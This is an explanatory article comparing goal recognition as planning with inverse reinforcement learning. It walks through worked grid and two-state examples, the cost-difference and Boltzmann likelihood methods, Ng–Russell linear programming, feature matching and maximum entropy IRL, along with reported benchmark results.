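# Goal recognition as planning compared with inverse reinforcement learning

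## What do goal recognition and inverse reinforcement learning each set out to infer?

Goal recognition infers what an agent is trying to achieve from watching part of what it does. The observing system, called the recognizer, has a list of possible goals and picks the one that best explains the behaviour of the observed agent, called the actor. Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from behaviour, but it infers a reward function, which gives every state or action a number. The actor presumably tries to maximize the total of these numbers over time. Goal recognition as planning belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning comes from machine learning.

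Typical uses show the difference. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) describes a service robot that watches a person in a kitchen and fetches the right utensils without interrupting to ask. The robot has to infer one intention quickly from a few movements. For inverse reinforcement learning, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a Google Maps project that learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The completed trips already included their destinations, so the project inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another.

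### Describing the world and the actor's choices

A planning domain is a model of the world that doesn't include a goal. It lists the facts that can be true or false and the available actions. For each action, it gives the facts the action requires, the facts it changes and its cost. In a kitchen, "the kettle is full" is a fact. Boiling the kettle is an action that requires this fact, makes "the water is hot" true and has a cost of, say, 1. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment.

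A goal is a condition on states that the actor is trying to make true, such as "there is tea in the cup". Many states satisfy this condition, whether or not the kitchen is tidy. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal has a lower cost. A planner is a program that finds plans.

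In a classical planning domain every action has exactly one outcome. A Markov decision process allows chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.) Switching on a kettle might boil the water nine times in ten and blow a fuse the tenth time. The reward function might pay 10 for pouring the tea and 0 for everything else. Most formulations add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, so that the actor seeks the largest expected value of

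r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, once the water is hot, a person might pour it straight away with probability 0.8 and fetch a biscuit first with probability 0.2. The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If γ is 0.9 and the policy always pours at the next opportunity, pouring now has a Q-value of 10, and fetching a biscuit first has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

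To predict what the actor will do, both fields also need a behavioural model, an assumption that links what an agent wants to what it does. The simplest is that the actor always behaves optimally. This assumption is brittle because most decision processes have exactly one best action in each state, so a perfect actor would never vary its choice there, while recorded behaviour nearly always varies. Rawat and Rust explain that economists address this by supposing that the actor sees something the observer does not, so a choice that looks random to the observer may be optimal given what the actor sees.

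The other common answer is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s.

The parameter β sets how reliably the actor picks the better action. In the kitchen, where pouring now is worth 1 more than the biscuit, an actor with β = 1 pours now 73% of the time and an actor with β = 3 pours now 95% of the time. At β = 0 the actor picks each action half the time, and as β grows its behaviour approaches optimal.

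Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and traces its form to R. Duncan Luce's work in 1959. Much of the argument for it rests on the requirement that the relative probability of two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values, regardless of what other actions are available. If there are at least three actions and better actions are always more likely, only the exponential form meets this requirement. Pitis also notes that the requirement fails when actions are near-copies of each other. For example, if a second, identical biscuit tin is added to the shelf and reaching for it counts as a separate action, the chance of pouring now at β = 1 drops from 73% to 58%, although the person's real options haven't changed.

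### Inputs and outputs

| | Goal recognition | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | A planning domain and a starting state | Usually the states, actions and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, without its reward function |
| Behaviour | One observation sequence O, often with gaps and often cut off before the actor finishes | A set of demonstrations, usually complete |
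| Hypotheses | A finite list of candidate goals, G | All reward functions of some chosen form, usually a continuous space |
| Output | One goal, or a probability for each goal in G | A reward function, often with a policy that maximizes it |

The goal recognition column follows *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), which defines the problem as a triple of domain (including the starting state), candidate goals and observations. Observations are actions in the order they happened, and a plan fits them if it contains the same actions in the same order, with any number of others in between. The plan "fill the kettle, boil it, fetch a cup, pour" fits the observations "fill, pour" but not "pour, fill". Other recognizers observe states instead of actions, for instance because a camera detects an object's position more reliably than what somebody did to it.

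Recognizers differ more in what they output. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method returned an unranked set of all the goals with an optimal plan that fits the observations. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the output as a ranking of the candidate goals or a probability distribution over them, which is closer to current practice. In *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021) leave the form of the solution out of their definition because approaches vary so much. They also observe that most versions of the task assume the true goal is among the candidates.

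Many other assumptions go unstated. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, counted 20 distinct assumptions in work on recognition from a domain model. Unless a paper specifies otherwise, the reader can generally assume that the actor has a single goal and keeps it, that being watched does not affect its behaviour, and that it shares the recognizer's model of the world, including costs. They also found that "noise" can mean either that the recognizer registered an action that never took place, perhaps through a faulty sensor, or that the actor took an inefficient step. A method built for one kind of noise may not handle the other.

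In inverse reinforcement learning, a demonstration is a recorded run of behaviour, normally by an actor who is good at the task. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual procedure as writing the reward function as a formula with adjustable parameters, then searching for the parameter values that best explain what the expert did. It calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. Some methods therefore return more than one answer. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions, the continuous counterpart of a probability for each goal on a list.

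Imitation learning copies the expert's policy directly, without inferring what the expert wanted. According to Arora and Doshi (2018) in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the main reason to infer a reward function instead is that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. Goals carry over in the same way. A person who wants tea still wants it after somebody moves the kettle, and will look for it.

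*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) treats goal recognition as a problem and inverse reinforcement learning as a way of learning that can help solve it. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to build a recognizer out of learned policies. But inverse reinforcement learning was first a problem and only later a set of methods, and the comparison is clearer when both are treated as problems.

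### A walker on a grid

One small example illustrates both methods. A walker stands at (0,0) on an infinite grid, where the first coordinate counts steps east and the second counts steps north. The walker can step north, east, south or west. Every step succeeds and costs 1.

The walker has three possible destinations: A at (0,4), due north of the start; B at (4,4), to the north-east; and C at (4,0), due east. The walker takes two steps north, to (0,2), and the observations stop there.

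This is a complete goal recognition problem. The planning domain is the grid with its four actions and their costs, the starting state is (0,0), the candidate goals are "the walker is at A", "the walker is at B" and "the walker is at C", and the observation sequence is "north, north". The recognizer has to return one of the three goals, or a probability for each.

The same scene gives inverse reinforcement learning little to work with, because two steps make a poor demonstration. A typical method would use several complete walks, each recorded up to the place where the walker stopped. It would then look for numbers that make those walks sensible when attached to the points of the grid or to the steps between them. A, B and C play no part unless the designer writes them into the form of the reward function. A point that nobody listed could get a high number, and a corner that the walker likes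 to avoid could get a low one.

### Where the two problems came from

Researchers studied plan recognition before they connected it with planners. Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*, set out an early general theory, in which a recognizer compares the actions it sees with a store of known plans. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives an example of such a plan library with four top-level activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check. Hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank consists of getting a gun and going to the bank, and the other two have one step each. A recognizer that learns only that somebody got a gun can conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to the bank, they may be robbing it, or they may be hunting and also cashing a check.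 Kautz's theory selects robbery because it prefers the explanation with the fewest separate activities.

This method works only if the library is complete. Kautz accepted this restriction and described the method as suitable for domains where a designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal. Letting the recognizer build new plans by chaining actions together would have produced infinitely many candidates, and there was no good way to control the search at the time.

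Meneguzzi and Pereira credit Neal Lesh and Oren Etzioni with the first practical recognizer to use a modern kind of domain model, in 1995. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner used existing planning algorithms to recognize goals. For each candidate goal, a planner checks whether some optimal plan fits the observations. People no longer have to write down the ways of achieving each goal, because the planner finds them, but they still have to write down the candidate goals.

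Cognitive scientists had reached a similar idea by studying how people understand one another. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treated understanding an action as inverting a model in which agents tend to act rationally. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave a fuller account and tested the idea on people. Sixteen participants watched a dot, introduced as an alien, move through a maze on a 17 by 9 grid with three marked destinations. When the animation paused at chosen moments, they rated how likely each destination was. The model gave the dot a small penalty for every move, assumed that it chose moves noisily according to a Boltzmann distribution, and used Bayes' rule (which revises a prior probability using new evidence) to calculate a probability for each destination.

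People's ratings followed the model closely, including in a case that a rule based only on the dot's direction would miss. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to destination B. When the dot passed the gap and went round the wall, participants rated B less likely, early on, than when the dot took the same path round a solid wall. The version of the model that fitted best in this experiment allowed the dot's goal to change on the way, a possibility that most later recognizers leave out. Masters and Vered credit Baker and colleagues, Ramírez and Geffner, and David Pattison and Derek Long (2010) with arriving independently at recognition from a model of the domain.

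Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly to help model human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They covered the case where the observer knows the actor's entire policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell wanted to infer the reward function both to acquire a skill from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimizing.

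Economists had by then been working on a closely related problem for more than a decade. They used dynamic discrete choice models to infer people's preferences from their choices over time, also treating those choices as a Markov decision process. John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, published an influential paper on this approach in 1987. Economists usually use it to predict how behaviour would change under an untried tax or rule. According to Rawat and Rust, the two literatures developed separately but arrived at similar mathematics, including the exponential choice formula.

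## How does a planner pick the likely goal from a given list?

A planning-based recognizer runs a planner separately for each candidate goal and compares the costs of the plans. A goal fits the observations well if the observed actions add little or no cost to reaching it.

### The 2009 test

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it fits the observations. In the grid example, moves between different cells are separate actions, so the observations are the walker's moves north from (0,0) to (0,1) and from (0,1) to (0,2). The shortest route to A, four steps north, contains both. The shortest routes to B take eight steps, and many begin with these two. The shortest route to C is four steps east, but a walker who first goes two steps north needs eight steps in total. The method therefore keeps A and B and rejects C.

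The recognizer can't list all the optimal plans and look for the observations in them, because there are usually too many. Even on this small grid, there are 70 shortest routes to B. Ramírez and Geffner instead build the observations into the planning problem as extra goals. For each observed action, they add a copy to the domain that does what the original does and also makes a new fact true, such as "observation 1 has happened". The second copy requires the first new fact, the third requires the second, and so on, which enforces the order. A plan that reaches the goal and makes all the new facts true must contain the whole observation sequence.

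Let G be a candidate goal and G′ the same goal with the new facts added. Their Theorem 7 states that G passes the test exactly when

c\*(G) = c\*(G′),

where c\* is the cost of an optimal plan in the enlarged domain. The right-hand side can't be lower than the left, since every plan for G′ is also a plan for G. If the two are equal, the best plan for G′ is also an optimal plan for G, and it contains the observations. For A and B the equation reads 4 = 4 and 8 = 8. For C it would have to be 4 = 8.

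Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the theorem with a puzzle about lettered blocks. Six blocks stand in a tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The actor is rearranging them to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", also from top to bottom. The recognizer sees the actor lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick T up from the table. According to the paper, each word costs 14 without the observations. With them, "tray" still costs 14 and the other two cost more, so only "tray" passes.

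The third action, picking T up again, makes "tray" the likely goal. In "tray", T goes on top of the finished tower, so it has to wait on the table until the other letters are in place. Picking it up again would be wasted effort for "year", which has no T, and for "yeast", where T is at the bottom and can stay where the actor first put it down.

The model is easy to adapt. If the recognizer sees facts instead of actions, the designer can represent each fact with a dummy action that requires the fact and changes nothing. If the recognizer didn't see an action that it would certainly have seen if it had happened, the designer can delete that action from the domain.

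Finding optimal plans is slow, however. Ramírez and Geffner tested the exact method on hundreds of problems from four domains. In Block Words, a blocks domain with about 20 candidate words per problem, it took around 20 minutes per problem. They also tried two approximations. The first modifies a fast planner, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans, so that it includes as many observations as it can, and then keeps the goals whose plans include the most. The second does no search. It makes one plan per goal in a simplified world where actions never make a fact false, so a block can be in two places at once, and counts the observations in that plan.

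The second approximation averaged between 0.1 and about 0.6 seconds per problem, depending on the domain. On Block Words, the overlap between its set of goals and the exact set (the number of goals in both sets divided by the number in either) was 76% when the recognizer was given a tenth of the actor's actions, and 94% when it was given all of them. In a navigation domain, the overlap was 100% once the recognizer was given 30% of the actions.

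### When every goal fails

The 2009 test assumes a perfectly efficient actor, so a single wasteful step can eliminate the true goal. In the Noisy Walk, an example from 2010, an actor starts at the centre of the bottom row of an 11 by 11 grid and heads for one of six destinations, labelled A to F (unrelated to the A, B and C above). Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The actor takes a roundabout path to E that isn't part of an optimal plan for any of the six destinations, so the 2009 test rejects them all, including E.

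Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability for each goal. For each goal G they compute two costs:

- c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observations in order;
- c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't.

The score is the difference Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O). If G was the actor's goal, a large positive Δ means that the observed actions were a large detour, and a negative Δ means that avoiding them would have required a detour. *Planning and Plan Recognition* (Geffner, 2011) applies the same idea to a grid where the actor moves up twice. These moves are least likely under the goals for which moving up is a detour.

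An ordinary, unmodified planner can compute both costs. The recognizer gives each observed action one extra effect instead of adding copies of actions as before. This effect marks the action as done if the previous observation is already marked, so the last observation's mark is true exactly when the whole sequence has happened in order. For each goal, the planner solves one problem in which that mark must be true at the end and another in which it must be false, so a list of 20 goals needs 40 planner calls.

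To turn the difference into a probability, the method applies Boltzmann rationality to whole plans:

P(O | G) = α′ exp(−β c(G, O)) and P(¬O | G) = α′ exp(−β c(G, ¬O)),

where α′ makes the two add up to 1. Solving for α′ gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))).

When Δ is 0 this likelihood is one half, and it falls towards 0 as the observed actions become a bigger detour. If every plan for G contains the observations, c(G, ¬O) is infinite and the likelihood is 1. In the kitchen, boiling the kettle has a likelihood of 1 if the goal is to make tea and the kettle is the only way to heat water. Bayes' rule then multiplies the likelihood by the prior probability of the goal, P(G), and rescales the results to sum to 1 over the list, even if no goal on it fits well.

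### The grid, worked through

For the walker who has taken two steps north, with β = 1 and equal priors, the numbers are:

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the two steps | Cheapest plan without them | Δ | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0,4) | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| B (4,4) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| C (4,0) | 8 | 4 | +4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A route to A that avoids the two observed steps must leave the direct line and return to it, which adds 2 steps. A walker going to B can start east instead without taking a longer route. The 2009 test could not separate A from B because the observations fit an optimal plan for each. The 2010 method ranks A higher because a walker heading there would almost have to start north.

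B and C also show why the method subtracts. The cheapest plan that contains the observations costs 8 for both, so that cost alone would make them equally good explanations. The subtraction accounts for C being only four steps away from the start. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) likewise points out that, in domains where large tasks break down into smaller ones, a recognizer that just picks the goal with the cheapest matching plan can choose one that required the actor to abandon a cheaper plan.

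With equal priors, β changes how far apart the goals' probabilities are but not their order. At β = 0.1 the three probabilities are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. As β grows they approach 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so B still has a one-in-three probability even if the actor is perfectly reliable.

The priors can change the order of the goals. If this walker goes to B twice as often as to either of the others, B becomes more likely than A, at 0.53 to 0.46. Meneguzzi and Pereira found that nearly all recognizers assume equal priors, and they consider this a weakness when the actor is trying to deceive.

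The method also ranks the goals in the Noisy Walk. After six moves, the lowest-cost plan for destination A that contains the observed path costs about 11.2, and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't costs about 8.1, a difference of 3.2. For C the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the path is about seven and a half times as likely for C as for A. A, B and C lead until the third step, C and D lead after the seventh, and E, the true goal, leads alone after the eleventh, having never been eliminated.

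### Only the cheapest plan counts

If lower-cost plans are exponentially more likely, the probability of the observations is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that contain them. The 2010 method's likelihood formula approximates this sum by its largest term, so one plan represents all the plans that contain the observations and another represents all those that don't. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this ignores the number of plans. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observations, the observations should be a third as likely as their absence, but the method treats the two as equally likely.

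On the grid, only 15 of B's 70 shortest routes begin with the two steps north. If the walker chose among shortest routes at random, the likelihood for B would be 15/70, or about 0.21, instead of 0.5. With a likelihood of 1 for A, the probabilities would then be 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. The single-plan method can't give A a probability above 0.67, however large β is. It correctly favours A here but understates the strength of the evidence.

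Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the two best plans are each unique or differ in cost. Route-finding on an open grid fits these conditions poorly because many routes tie. One remedy is to sum over several good plans, as Shirin Sohrabi, Anton Riabov and Octavian Udrea did in 2016 with a planner that returns many near-optimal plans at once. The 2026 hierarchical recognizer still uses the approximation, keeping one representative plan, and its paper cites the 2010 paper for this.

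### Is the second planner call necessary?

The 2009 paper ended by suggesting a simpler score, c(G, O) − c(G), which is the cost of a plan that contains the observations minus the cost of an unrestricted optimal plan. Since c(G) doesn't depend on the observations, the planner computes it only once per goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved that putting this score into the 2010 formula gives identical results under all but one set of conditions. In path-planning, it took less than half the time.

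An optimal plan for G either contains the observations or doesn't, so c(G) is the smaller of c(G, O) and c(G, ¬O). The two scores can therefore differ only when every optimal plan for G contains the observations, as is the case for destination A. The simpler score is 0 for both A and B, which gives them probabilities of 0.49 each and C 0.02. In return for the saving, the recognizer loses the distinction that the 2010 method added.

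For route-finding, Masters and Sardina also dropped the history of observations. The length of the path walked so far is the same for every candidate goal, so it can't affect their order under the simpler score. That leaves the distance from the current position to the goal minus the distance from the start to the goal. On the grid this is −2 for A, −2 for B and +2 for C, the same ranking as before. Their example is an airport, where a passenger may cross the terminal several times to buy a newspaper or a coffee before going to a gate. The system needs only the passenger's entry point and current location, and it can compute the probabilities for every location in advance.

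A recognizer that updates its answer as the actor moves has to run again after each new observation. The 2010 method then needs 2 × |G| × |O| planner calls in total, where |G| is the number of candidate goals and |O| the number of observations. With ten goals and twenty observations, that is 400 calls. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, an online method by Mor Vered and Gal Kaminka needs at most |G| × (|O| + 1) calls, or 210 in this case, and at best one per goal.

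### How well it worked

In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six domains with 2 to 20 candidate goals. Besides Block Words, they used a grid on which an actor moves keys through locked cells, a logistics problem with trucks and planes, and three domains derived from other researchers' plan libraries. In Intrusion Detection a hacker attacks up to 20 servers, in Campus the recognizer tracks a student's movements, and in Kitchen it infers from the objects and appliances somebody uses whether the meal is breakfast, lunch or dinner. They gave all goals equal priors and all actions a cost of 1.

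They compared an optimal planner with LAMA, a planner that accepts good-enough plans. LAMA either improved its plans for up to 240 seconds per problem or, in a greedy mode, stopped at the first plan it found. Quality is the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first or tied for first. Each figure is an average over about 15 problems.

| Domain (average number of goals) | Optimal planner, 10% of actions seen | Optimal planner, all seen | Greedy LAMA, 10% seen | Greedy LAMA, all seen |
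|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Words (20) | 1.00 in 1,184 s | 1.00 in 2,100 s | 0.00 in 53 s | 0.73 in 53 s |
| Intrusion Detection (15) | 1.00 in 26 s | 1.00 in 179 s | 1.00 in 4 s | 1.00 in 6 s |
| Logistics (10) | 0.90 in 121 s | 1.00 in 525 s | 0.60 in 4 s | 1.00 in 8 s |
| Grid with keys (7.5) | 0.75 in 73 s | 1.00 in 436 s | 0.75 in 4 s | 1.00 in 13 s |
| Kitchen (3) | 0.88 in 78 s | 1.00 in 488 s | 0.88 in 1.6 s | 1.00 in 0.8 s |
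| Campus (2) | 0.93 in 0.7 s | 1.00 in 1.6 s | 0.67 in 0.7 s | 1.00 in 0.8 s |

With the longer time limit, LAMA matched the optimal planner's quality everywhere except on Block Words with 10% of the actions seen, where it scored 0.75. Greedy LAMA did well in most domains once it had seen half the actions. It probably failed on Block Words because of the subtraction. When the right answer depends on a difference of one or two steps, a plan that is a few steps too long can reverse the difference.

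A recognizer can get a perfect score even when several goals tie. On Block Words with 10% of the actions seen, the optimal planner left an average of six words tied for first place. Even with exact costs, the method can pick the wrong goal. If a walker going to B happens to start north, A will come out as the more likely goal. Ramírez and Geffner regard this as reasonable, since A does predict those steps better.

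*An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) found that the 2009 method recognized goals more accurately than the probabilistic method in its experiments, and used the 2009 method as its baseline.

Both methods also inherit the difficulty of planning. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so it is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* notes that turning recognition into planning doesn't make it easier. Many later recognizers therefore avoid full planning. A common alternative uses landmarks, actions that every plan for a goal must include, and scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that the actor has already performed. In that paper's tests on four domains, a landmark recognizer took about three seconds per problem. Its answer included the true goal 45% of the time when it had seen 10% of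 the actions, and 99% when it had seen all of them.

All these scores also call for caution because of how the test behaviour was generated. In four of the six 2010 domains, the observations came from optimal plans, so the simulated actors behaved much as the method assumes. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that the problem persists because nearly all later work tests on the same problems or ones derived from them, all with behaviour generated by planners. They produced five different plans for each goal and tested a landmark recognizer on every version. With 10% of the actions seen, its accuracy was 85% on the old problems and 76% on the new ones when a goal counted as recognized only if the recognizer got all five versions right. In one blocks puzzle with half the actions seen, it identified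 the goal from just one of the five plans.

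## How does inverse reinforcement learning get a reward function out of demonstrations?

The possible reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning form a continuous space, so a method cannot list them and test each one. Most methods instead guess a reward function, compute how an actor who wanted that reward would behave, compare this with the demonstrations, adjust the guess and repeat.

### The rewards that make a policy optimal

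Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the actor's whole policy and all the transition probabilities, and the reward depends only on the state. Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the expected discounted reward from s onwards under the actor's policy. The actor collects the reward R(s) in state s whatever it does there, so its choice of action matters only because it affects which state comes next. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to prove that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to next states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action.

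The values follow from the rewards. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P for the table of transition probabilities under the policy. Then V = R + γPV, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. If Pₐ is the same table for an alternative action a, the condition becomes

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

This is one inequality for each state and each alternative action, and all of them are linear in R.

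Suppose an actor can be in state 1 or state 2, and at each step it can stay or switch. It starts in state 1, switches to state 2 and stays there for good. The value of state 2 is R(2)/(1 − γ), and the value of state 1 is R(1) + γV(2). In both states the actor picks the action that leads to state 2 over the one that leads to state 1, so both inequalities come down to V(2) ≥ V(1). Since V(2) − V(1) = (1 − γ)V(2) − R(1) = R(2) − R(1), the condition is simply

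R(2) ≥ R(1).

Rewards of 0 and 1 make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, and so do rewards of −3 and −2, or 0 and 0. If every state has a reward of 0, every policy is optimal, so this reward function is consistent with any behaviour. The ambiguity goes further than this, but even in these cases a method needs a rule for choosing among reward functions.

Ng and Russell's rule prefers rewards that clearly separate the actor's policy from the alternatives, and that are small. For each state they take the gap in value between the actor's action and the next best one. They add up the gaps, subtract λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and maximize the result subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of any reward. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. In the example, with a cap of 1, the quantity to maximize is

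2(R(2) − R(1)) − λ(|R(1)| + |R(2)|).

If λ is below 2, the best choice is R(1) = −1 and R(2) = 1. If λ is above 2, the best choice is all zeros again, so too heavy a penalty gives the answer that the rule should exclude.

Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different rule, which requires every gap to be at least 1 and then minimizes the total size of the rewards. This rules out the all-zero reward but leaves a tie between (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which are equally small. They were mainly concerned with observers who have to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, since a reward that fits the estimates may not make the policy optimal under the true probabilities. They proved how many samples are enough when some reward makes the policy strictly better than its alternatives. When no such reward exists, no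 finite number is enough.

For large worlds, and for actors whose policy is known only from recorded runs, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

A feature φ is a number that describes the state, such as a car's speed or whether it is in the right-hand lane. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm finds only their weights. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the weights under which the recorded behaviour beats that policy by the most. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection of policies to beat, and repeats.

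### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this loop a stopping point and a guarantee. They defined the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

With a reward of the weighted form, the value of a policy is just w · μ(π). Two policies with nearly the same feature expectations therefore earn nearly the same reward under any weights of bounded size, including the actor's true ones. The algorithm can match the actor's performance without knowing what the actor wanted:

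1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations to get the actor's feature expectations, μ_E. Pick any policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the actor beats every policy so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ, add its μ to the collection, and go back to step 2.

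In the two-state world, let the features be "in state 1" and "in state 2", with γ = 0.9. The actor spends one step in state 1 and the rest in state 2, so μ_E = (1, 9). If the first policy stays in state 1 forever, its μ is (10, 0). The weights that best separate μ_E from this μ point along μ_E − μ = (−9, 9), which becomes (−0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1. The optimal policy for that reward is to switch to state 2 and stay there. Its μ equals μ_E, so the margin falls to 0 and the algorithm stops. If the arbitrary first policy had already been to switch and stay, the algorithm would have stopped at once without learning any reward.

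The number of demonstrations the proof requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, with a hidden reward in a few of the blocks, where 30% of moves did not go as intended. The method came close to the actor's performance with a few demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by a program that copied the actor's action in every state it had seen.

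Abbeel and Ng also recorded two minutes of simulated motorway driving in each of five styles and ran 30 rounds of the algorithm on each. From a considerate driver it learned a weight of −0.077 for collisions and 0.032 for the right-hand lane. From a driver who hit as many cars as possible it learned +0.234 for collisions. The fifth driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. For this driver the algorithm learned 0.813 for the middle lane and a small positive weight, 0.009, for collisions, although the driver was indifferent to them. The learned policies reproduced each style, but Abbeel and Ng had to pick them by inspection from the 30 or so that the algorithm produced, and they warned that it is not guaranteed to recover a driver's true weights.

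### Making better paths exponentially more likely

Feature matching has trouble with imperfect actors. Suppose four recorded runs in the two-state world each start in state 1 and last two moves. Two runs switch to state 2 at once and stay there, one stays in state 1 for a move before switching, and one switches and then goes back. They visit state 2 an average of 1.5 times. No single optimal policy for a reward that prefers one state gives that average, so Abbeel and Ng's method has to mix policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run. A mix in which 75% of runs go straight to state 2 and 25% never leave state 1 matches the average, but it never produces a run that switches late or goes back.

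Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing, among all the probability distributions over paths that match the features, the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference between paths beyond what the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ comes out as

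P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where f_ζ is the total of each feature along the path, θ is the list of reward weights and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with more reward is exponentially more likely.

To find θ, the method raises the probability of the demonstrations step by step. The direction of each step is the gap between two averages:

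(average features in the demonstrations) − (average features that the model predicts with the current θ).

If the actors visit state 2 more often than the model predicts, the weight on state 2 goes up. In the example, let θ be the reward for each visit to state 2. At θ = 0, all four possible paths are equally likely and the model predicts 1 visit, 0.5 fewer than the demonstrations average. At θ = 0.5, it predicts 1.24 visits. The prediction matches the demonstrations at θ = log 3, or about 1.10, where the model switches to state 2 or stays there with probability 0.75 at each move. The earlier condition showed only that R(2) ≥ R(1). Because the demonstrations contain mistakes, we can now estimate the size of the difference, assuming the actor's reliability is fixed at 1. If the demonstrations had no mistakes, θ would increase without limit.

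The number of paths doubles with every extra move, so the method can't list them all. Instead, a backward pass starts from the last step and, for each state, adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue. These sums give the probability of each action in that state. A forward pass then uses the probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, and these visit counts give the predicted features.

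The distribution over whole paths can give routes different probabilities than Boltzmann rationality over single actions does. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same road. The action-by-action model scores each first road by its best continuation, so each road gets 50%, and the two routes that share a road get 25% each. The path model gives each route a third. The same issue arose with the walker on the grid, where the number of shortest routes ought to affect the likelihood of a goal.

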